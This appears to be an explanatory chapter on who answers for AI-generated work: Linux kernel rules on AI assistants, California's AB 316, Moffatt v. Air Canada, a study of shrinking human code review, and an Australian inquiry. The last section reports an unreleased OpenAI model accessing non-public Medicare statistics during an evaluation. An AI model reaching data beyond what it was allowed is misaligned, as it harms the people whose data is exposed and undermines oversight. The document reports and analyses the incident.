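The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers and phones, has a stricter rule. Its developers add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change they submit to certify that they have the right to contribute the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify this. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it and take full responsibility for it.

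A second line, "Assisted-by", discloses that AI helped. It originally had to name the model, but Brauner (2026) removed the name in *coding-assistants*, a July change to the rules, because it was "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and gave developers almost no useful information. The line now contains only "LLM", for large language model.

The rules also cover AI assistants that look for bugs. The assistant has to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write and test a fix, and state what it couldn't test, because maintainers (the developers who decide which changes to accept) were wasting time on unverified reports. It must never send anything itself. In Feng's terms, the person who sends the report is an approver, but the kernel's rules require that person to do much more than click to approve.

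Other developers can't easily tell whether the person who signed a change has read it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for the rules, promised to write them down but not to enforce them. The kernel's licence also disclaims any warranty, so someone who signs carelessly mainly risks losing other developers' trust.

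The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Nobody seems to have won a case with that argument before the law ruled it out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, found no examples. Two business groups opposed the draft, fearing it would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text, in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, largely meets that objection by letting defendants present other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was partly at fault.

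If the booking agent's waiting-list rule delayed a cancer diagnosis in California, the hospital couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent. It could still argue that the delay made no difference to the patient's health, that the agent's developer should share the blame, or that no reasonable hospital would have foreseen the mistake. If a court accepted the last argument from both the hospital and the developer, the patient might receive no compensation, which is close to the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

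The best-known attempt to deny responsibility for an AI system was Air Canada's, in a dispute over a few hundred dollars. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, and the airline refused to pay.

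In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a "separate legal entity". That phrase is the tribunal's own description of the argument, although the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a news report that attributes it to the airline.

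The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Calling the chatbot a coworker wouldn't have helped Air Canada, because employers generally answer for what their staff tell customers. But Moffatt is a weak precedent. It was a small claim decided without an oral hearing, and Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal, so a better-prepared company might win on its contract. The Civil Resolution Tribunal needed only a few paragraphs of ordinary negligence law to decide who should pay, although RAND warns of a "legal vacuum" when AI causes harm.

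### Twice as much code to review

The kernel's rule assumes that the person who signs has read the code and can explain it. Doing both becomes harder as agents write more of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company that provided AI coding tools with no limit on their use. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

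He et al. studied 802 developers at one company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but only part of that increase was clearly due to AI tools. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that adoption increased output by 46 per cent. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

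The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The table converts the study's percentages into counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The counts are approximate because the starting percentages may not all come from the same months.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Another person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
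| Another person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No other person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers therefore commented on more changes, but the number of changes that nobody other than the author had reviewed rose about ninefold. The author may not have read all of the code either, but the study didn't measure this. Over the same period, the share of changes that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

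The typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals they gave without comment roughly doubled. Good code may need no comment, so these approvals don't prove that reviewers skipped the code, but the pattern looks more like a shortage of time than a sudden improvement in the code.

Less human review doesn't seem to have done the company obvious harm. The best evidence in the study is that developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of pull requests, and authors weren't especially likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix. But these measures wouldn't detect a mistake like the one in the hospital's waiting list. The code would run without errors, nobody would reverse it, and urgent patients would wait longer until someone noticed. He and colleagues make a similar point about incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also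 studied only one company.

Studies of open-source projects give mixed results on whether people review code less when it is made with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code passed faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. That seems backwards, because people who don't know a project well are the least likely to notice what a change might break.

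Suppose Ruth approves the waiting-list change without a comment at the end of a long day, and a patient's diagnosis comes late. The record lists her as the person who approved the change, although the agent chose the rule, so she faces an accountability-authority asymmetry similar to the bankers'. Unlike a bank clerk, she could have refused, but she didn't have time to find out that she should.

### Reviewing changes by risk

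The hospital could concentrate its reviewers' time on the changes that could do the most harm. If people reviewed every change thoroughly, it would need more reviewers each time its agents got faster. Suppose one reviewer has ten hours a week for 40 changes, or 15 minutes each. If automated tests and an AI reviewer handle the 28 least risky changes, such as new colours on a staff page, she has 50 minutes for each of the other 12. The tests also check every change in the same way at any hour, and a person's approval without comment after a hurried look adds little to them.

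He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and monitoring which code nobody looks at any more. Deciding in advance matters because a reviewer with 20 changes waiting has an incentive to consider most of them low-risk.

As in the Swedish mammography trial, this way of saving time depends on rating the risk correctly. A harmless-looking change to the wording of the hospital's text messages could stop cancellations from going through if the new message tells patients to reply "C" and the software recognises only "cancel". The risk rating should therefore depend on what a change could affect, and the agent that wrote the change shouldn't rate it.

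An automated test that replies "C" would catch the wording mistake. Tests are less help with the waiting list if the agent writes them, because an agent that chose to put the longest wait first will probably test for that order. The nurse who manages the list could supply a better test without reading any code, such as checking that a patient with suspected cancer goes ahead of one due for a routine check-up.

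AI reviewers also create work for developers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 per cent of developers said they checked whether the AI's comments on a pull request were valid. The paper's results don't support the claim that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review, although teams may have adopted it because they were already overloaded. A quarter of developers used AI to decide which changes needed the most attention, which may be a better use of it than writing more comments.

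Someone still has to answer for the changes that skip human review. The fairest choice is the person who decided that such changes could skip it, because that person had time to think and the power to decide otherwise.

### OpenAI and the Australian inquiry

In 2026, OpenAI had to answer in public for what its agent did. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, during an evaluation. OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company learned of the incident in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a publicly available address.

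On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said. Sam Altman, who heads the company, had declined to appear.

Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and so had wanted to contact technical staff instead of ministers. OpenAI says it now notifies those affected before it fully understands what happened. It told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours.

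The committee could make the company explain itself in public, but it could not impose a legal penalty. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the incident had broken Australian law. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the access if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. The government was also considering whether to make such reports compulsory, which OpenAI said it would welcome.
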